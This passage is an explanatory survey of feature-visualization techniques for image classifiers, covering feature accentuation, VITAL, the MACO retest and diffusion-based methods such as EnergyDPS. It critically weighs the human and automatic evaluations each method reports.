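The penalty's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. A penalty on pixel differences leaves faint patterns across the background. Hamblin and colleagues explain why with an image striped in two similar grays. Pixel by pixel, the striped image is closer to a plain image of either gray than the two plain images are to each other, although people notice the stripes at once. The stripes also cause a large change in the network's early layers, so a penalty there suppresses them. A penalty in a late layer allows distortions again. The weight λ also needs tuning, because a low value lets hallucinations spread and a high one leaves the photograph unchanged. The useful range differs between networks but varies little between images.

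The researchers then ran a version of Geirhos and colleagues' test. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, accentuated each toward its own class, and correlated the resulting activations with those of other photographs of that class. Conventional visualizations again correlated poorly. With a moderate λ, the accentuated photographs correlated better with real ones than the real ones did with each other, so the researchers call them "super-natural". With λ at 0, the images became more like conventional feature visualizations. With a very high λ, correlations were excellent in early layers but worse in later ones.

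Some of this success is to be expected, because the program starts from a photograph of the right class and is penalized for moving away from it. Beating real photographs is more impressive, though it probably means that exaggerating a class's typical features makes an image more like the average member. The experiment also covers only the easiest case, since it included no images accentuated toward a wrong class. People are more likely to need an explanation when a network gives an unexpected answer, as when InceptionV1 classified a barber shop as a truck, apparently because a wrinkled curtain looked like a truck's side.

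A later experiment tested accentuated images on a monkey's neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust one as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Both networks predicted the neurons' responses to photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to accentuate images so that they would drive the neurons to chosen levels of activity. The networks differed greatly on this task, and the robust one gave precise control. Networks that perform similarly on photographs can evidently differ on optimized images. However, the experiment measures how well each network models a brain, and an accentuated image that doesn't affect a monkey's neurons as intended may still be faithful to the network that produced it.

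Accentuation does not provide the general answer that feature visualization was meant to provide. Starting from a photograph of a wheel should reveal the dog-and-wheel unit's hidden response, but the researcher has to think of trying one. The result can also suggest that the network detected things it did not. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a photograph of an iguana toward "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph inhibited most, the program still added school-bus features. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change, so the amount of change does not indicate how much of the feature was there.

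To address this, they cover the accentuated image with a mask, computed by a separate method that scores how much each region contributes to the unit's activation. They scale the scores across many photographs, so the mask can hide a whole image if the feature is absent. The viewer then relies on the mask to tell whether the iguana contains anything the network treats as a school bus, and uses the accentuation only to see what it looks like.

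## Matching real images' statistics and sampling from diffusion models

Whereas feature accentuation begins with one photograph, VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, begins with a random image and uses about 50 photographs as a guide. It alters the image until the activations in several layers follow the same distribution as they do for the photographs, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. Filling the frame with noses may keep raising a nose detector's activation under ordinary gradient ascent, but it raises the error in VITAL because photographs of dogs rarely contain so many noses.

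For a class output, the photographs are a random sample of that class. For a hidden unit, the program cuts the training images into crops and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different image.

A 2020 method called DeepInversion also used feature statistics, but raised the class score at the same time. It makes images in batches, and Görgün and colleagues found that its results depend heavily on the batch size. It does not produce images for hidden units.

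### How VITAL compares distributions

The loss treats each channel separately. Suppose a channel has only three positions, with activations [3, 1, 2] for the generated image and [0, 10, 5] for a photograph. The program gives the photograph's largest value to the position where the generated image is strongest, the middle value to the next strongest, and the smallest to the weakest. The targets are therefore [10, 0, 5], and the loss is the mean squared error:

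[(3 − 10)² + (1 − 0)² + (2 − 5)²] / 3 = 59/3 ≈ 19.7

With many photographs, the program sorts each one's values and averages the sorted lists before assigning targets. It sums the losses over about five layers, adds small penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values, and backpropagates the total to the pixels.

Without sorting, the loss would compare 3 with 0 and 1 with 10, which would push the new image to copy the photograph's layout. Sorting ignores layout, so photographs with the object in different places can be used together. But the loss contains little information about how parts fit together. Complex scenes such as an ambulance came out poorly, and Görgün and colleagues attribute the missing local detail in their Persian cat image to the loss.

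Matching activations alone would also copy whatever usually accompanies a feature. If most photographs of birds include grass, grass would appear in the image for a beak detector. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before comparing distributions. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to its response. This weighting is meant to keep accompanying content out of the image, but inaccurate scores would make the image less faithful.

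By default, VITAL leaves out relevance scores when visualizing class outputs. In ResNet50, all the matched layers come before the one that computes class scores, so without relevance scores, scrambling a class unit's weights would not change its visualization. When the researchers added relevance scores, the image for "agaric", a mushroom, was reduced to the cap and the color of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

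### The retest of MACO

Görgün and colleagues made three images per ImageNet class with each method. They checked how often ResNet50 and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, assigned ResNet50's visualizations to the intended class.

| Images | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
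| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL's 99.9% is weak evidence, because the loss makes the activations just before the class scores resemble those that images of the class produce. Its FID is weak evidence too, because the researchers computed it from ResNet50's own features. But CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognized VITAL's almost as often as it recognized photographs.

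The 29% for MACO is more surprising because MACO had optimized each image to maximize one class score, yet the same network scored another class higher for most of them. It classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Perhaps other class scores rose along with the intended one, or images optimized through small crops work less well when the network processes the whole image.

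These figures seem to contradict Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognized 91% of MACO's images for a ResNet. But both that 91% and the retest's 29% depend on how the images were made and tested. Fel and colleagues used a revised ResNet, one image for each of 500 classes, and images 512 pixels wide, while the retest used the original ResNet50 and images 224 pixels wide. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images 1,024 pixels wide, ResNet50 recognized only 2% of them, although the researchers found the larger images easier to read.

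The retest does help show whether fixing the magnitudes is useful by itself, which MACO's ablation study left open. The retest's Fourier method used MACO's crops and noise, so the two methods differed only in whether the magnitudes were fixed. CLIP recognized MACO's images more often than the Fourier images on all five networks tested, though never more than 18% of MACO's. FID results were mixed. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to help, but not nearly enough to make the images reliably recognizable.

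### Hidden units and human judgments

Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50. They calculated the probability that a generated image would activate the neuron more strongly than one of those photographs did. This probability averaged 26% for MACO, 31% for the Fourier method and 56% for VITAL.

So MACO's images usually activated these neurons less than the best photographs did, which is a poor result for a method meant to maximize activation. Borowski and colleagues had found the reverse with the Fourier method on InceptionV1. The crops and noise, which also lowered the class scores in MACO's ablation study, may explain the difference.

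The main human study had 58 participants and three parts. In the first two, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well class images fit a given word, then how well images for hidden units fit the crops that activate those units most. In the third, they described class images without being told the class, and a text model scored each description's similarity to the class name. VITAL did best in all three parts, and in the third its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion.

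The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because participants were not given a label. The comparison with crops is close to circular, since VITAL optimizes its images toward the statistics of such crops. Participants were not asked to predict what the network would do in any of the three parts.

A second study, with 42 people, did. It repeated the occlusion task on four class outputs and nine hidden units.

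| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |

The class percentages are consistent with 39 correct answers out of 42 for MACO and 38 for the Fourier method, a difference of one answer. There was also no group that answered without seeing images. In MACO's pilot, such a group scored 83% on class outputs, so much of this accuracy may not depend on the images.

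### How much the reference photographs supply

If a program shapes an image to match photographs of tigers, a recognizable tiger is not much of a discovery. Görgün and colleagues report experiments that bear on this objection. When they chose reference photographs without regard to class or activation, the images became incoherent. When they added photographs from outside the class to the usual 50, the two recognition scores separated:

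| Photographs added from outside the class | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The visible content evidently depends on which photographs the researcher selects. ResNet50's accuracy stayed the same when that content changed, so accuracy is a poor test of whether the picture is right.

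The objection isn't decisive, because the program uses the photographs only through the network's activations and so cannot match details that the network discards. For hidden units, the choice of crops and the relevance scores also depend on the unit. VITAL can also separate a unit's different responses by clustering the crops and making an image for each cluster. For one ResNet50 channel, the images showed a mattress and a race car; for another, they showed a burrito and a dog's body. Separate images address the dog-and-wheel problem better than any single image can, provided the crops include both dogs and wheels.

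But anyone who can run VITAL already has the photographs, so the generated image has to add something to them, such as showing that only the beak matters. No study has compared people who saw VITAL's images with people who saw only the crops. The method also can't easily reveal a response that never occurs in the reference images, and finding such responses was one of the original reasons for optimizing an image. Success on the layer-by-layer test of Geirhos and colleagues would partly follow from the method itself, since VITAL optimizes for similar activations in those layers.

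### Steering a diffusion model with words

VITAL's images look more like paintings than photographs. Diffusion models can produce realistic images. During training, a diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many of these models also accept a text prompt.

DiffExplainer and DEXTER use a diffusion model as a learned prior and optimize the prompt instead of the image. If s(x) is the unit's activation and p(x | c) is the distribution of images that the model generates from prompt c, the program looks for

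c* = argmax E[ s(x) ], with x drawn from p(x | c)

DiffExplainer adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, so its prompt need not consist of real words, while DEXTER searches for real words.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts work well for a class such as "candle" but are too limited for hidden units, which may respond to a texture or a curve that no phrase describes. In their test of a unit that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. The test covered only one unit and was run by the developers of a competing method. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on the same unit, so prompts made of free numbers can activate it strongly, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues found the images hard to interpret.

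### Sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou and colleagues also object to maximization itself, because the most activating image may be an outlier, even among natural-looking images, and shows nothing about the unit's weaker responses. They propose showing how the mix of natural images would change if images that strongly activate the unit became more common.

Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least some target, they choose the one closest to p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. With a multiplier β for the activation target, setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/p) = βs + constant, and so

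q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

Each image keeps its natural frequency, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. Suppose there are only three images, with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and activations 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives the second row:

| | Image 1 (s = 0) | Image 2 (s = 1) | Image 3 (s = 2) | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
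| Natural frequency | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| β = 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

A maximizer shows only the third image. The sampler with β = 1 also shows the second, which activates the unit moderately and is twice as common in nature. As β grows, the sampler turns into a maximizer.

The same argument applies to natural exemplars, which are selected with a cutoff. Keeping only images with an activation of at least 1 gives frequencies of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, with an average activation of 1.33. A tilted distribution with the same average has frequencies of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.54. Its divergence from p is 0.72, compared with 1.20 for the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is never farther from p than a cutoff with the same average. However, it may not be easier to understand, since people may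 learn more from images that all activate the unit.

Their program, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from this distribution. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image. The program computes the unit's activation on that prediction, finds its gradient with respect to the current noisy image, and adds a small push in that direction to the normal step. The proof of exact sampling covers an ideal version that needs a correction at every noise level. Nobody can calculate that correction in general, so EnergyDPS uses the push instead. It also departs from the formula by turning the push off once the activation passes a cap.

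For one unit, samples at low activations showed green courts with painted lines, while samples at high activations showed a tennis ball in varying surroundings. A single maximized image would probably have shown only the ball.

### The DINOv3 tests

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a 2025 vision model. Their units were directions rather than neurons, and came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They compared the methods on 100 units at similar average activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer).

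Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four images at a time without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

| Method | Human average | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

EnergyDPS's advantage over MACO in the human ratings comes largely from one person, who gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The other three people rated EnergyDPS higher by 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42. The individual scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS and 2.02 for MACO, but the published averages are 2.92 and 1.92. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

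The losing method may not have been MACO. The appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a program that optimizes pixels directly instead of phases. If that description is accurate, the study doesn't test MACO.

The choice of unit mattered almost as much as the method. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.24 for 100 ordinary neurons, compared with 2.90 for the sparse directions. Some of the problems with earlier visualizations may therefore come from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which no image generator can fix.

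EnergyDPS also did best on two automatic image-quality scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, though on NRQM it barely beat DiffExplainer (6.78 to 6.75). But these scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues also tried a diffusion model trained only on faces, which is plainly the wrong prior for most of these units. The scores fell but stayed above those of the MACO baseline, at 0.48 against 0.42 on QualiCLIP and 6.74 against 4.49 on NRQM.

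Readability ratings have a similar weakness. A program that produced four sharp images of teapots for every unit would get excellent ratings, and raters would agree on the description. Matching the activations rules out that extreme case, but not subtler ones. In another experiment, the researchers added a prompt for a great white shark to EnergyDPS. As they increased the prompt's influence, the content changed drastically while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against text guidance, but it applies equally to the diffusion model, because if a prompt can determine what the image shows without lowering the activation, so can the prior.

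Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that a natural-image prior may favor plausible images and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Nguyen and colleagues had warned of the same risk with GAN priors. The rating study could not detect this failure because it did not ask people to predict a unit's response to new images.

### Older recipes in current research

Researchers who need a quick look at a unit often still use older methods. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) checked a "golf ball" direction in an 18-layer ResNet by optimizing pixels rather than Fourier coefficients, with a total variation penalty and random transformations. The resulting image had the dimpled texture of a golf ball, and heatmaps on real photographs supported the interpretation.

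In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used the 2017 recipe of Olah and colleagues, though they cited the experiments that cast doubt on it. They studied what simple classifiers learn when trained to find a concept in ResNet50's activations. The optimized image for "car" contained roads and vegetation, and so did the photographs that best matched the classifier's direction. For "building", heatmaps showed that the classifier often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. The researchers note that other visualization methods do not easily reveal this shortcut.
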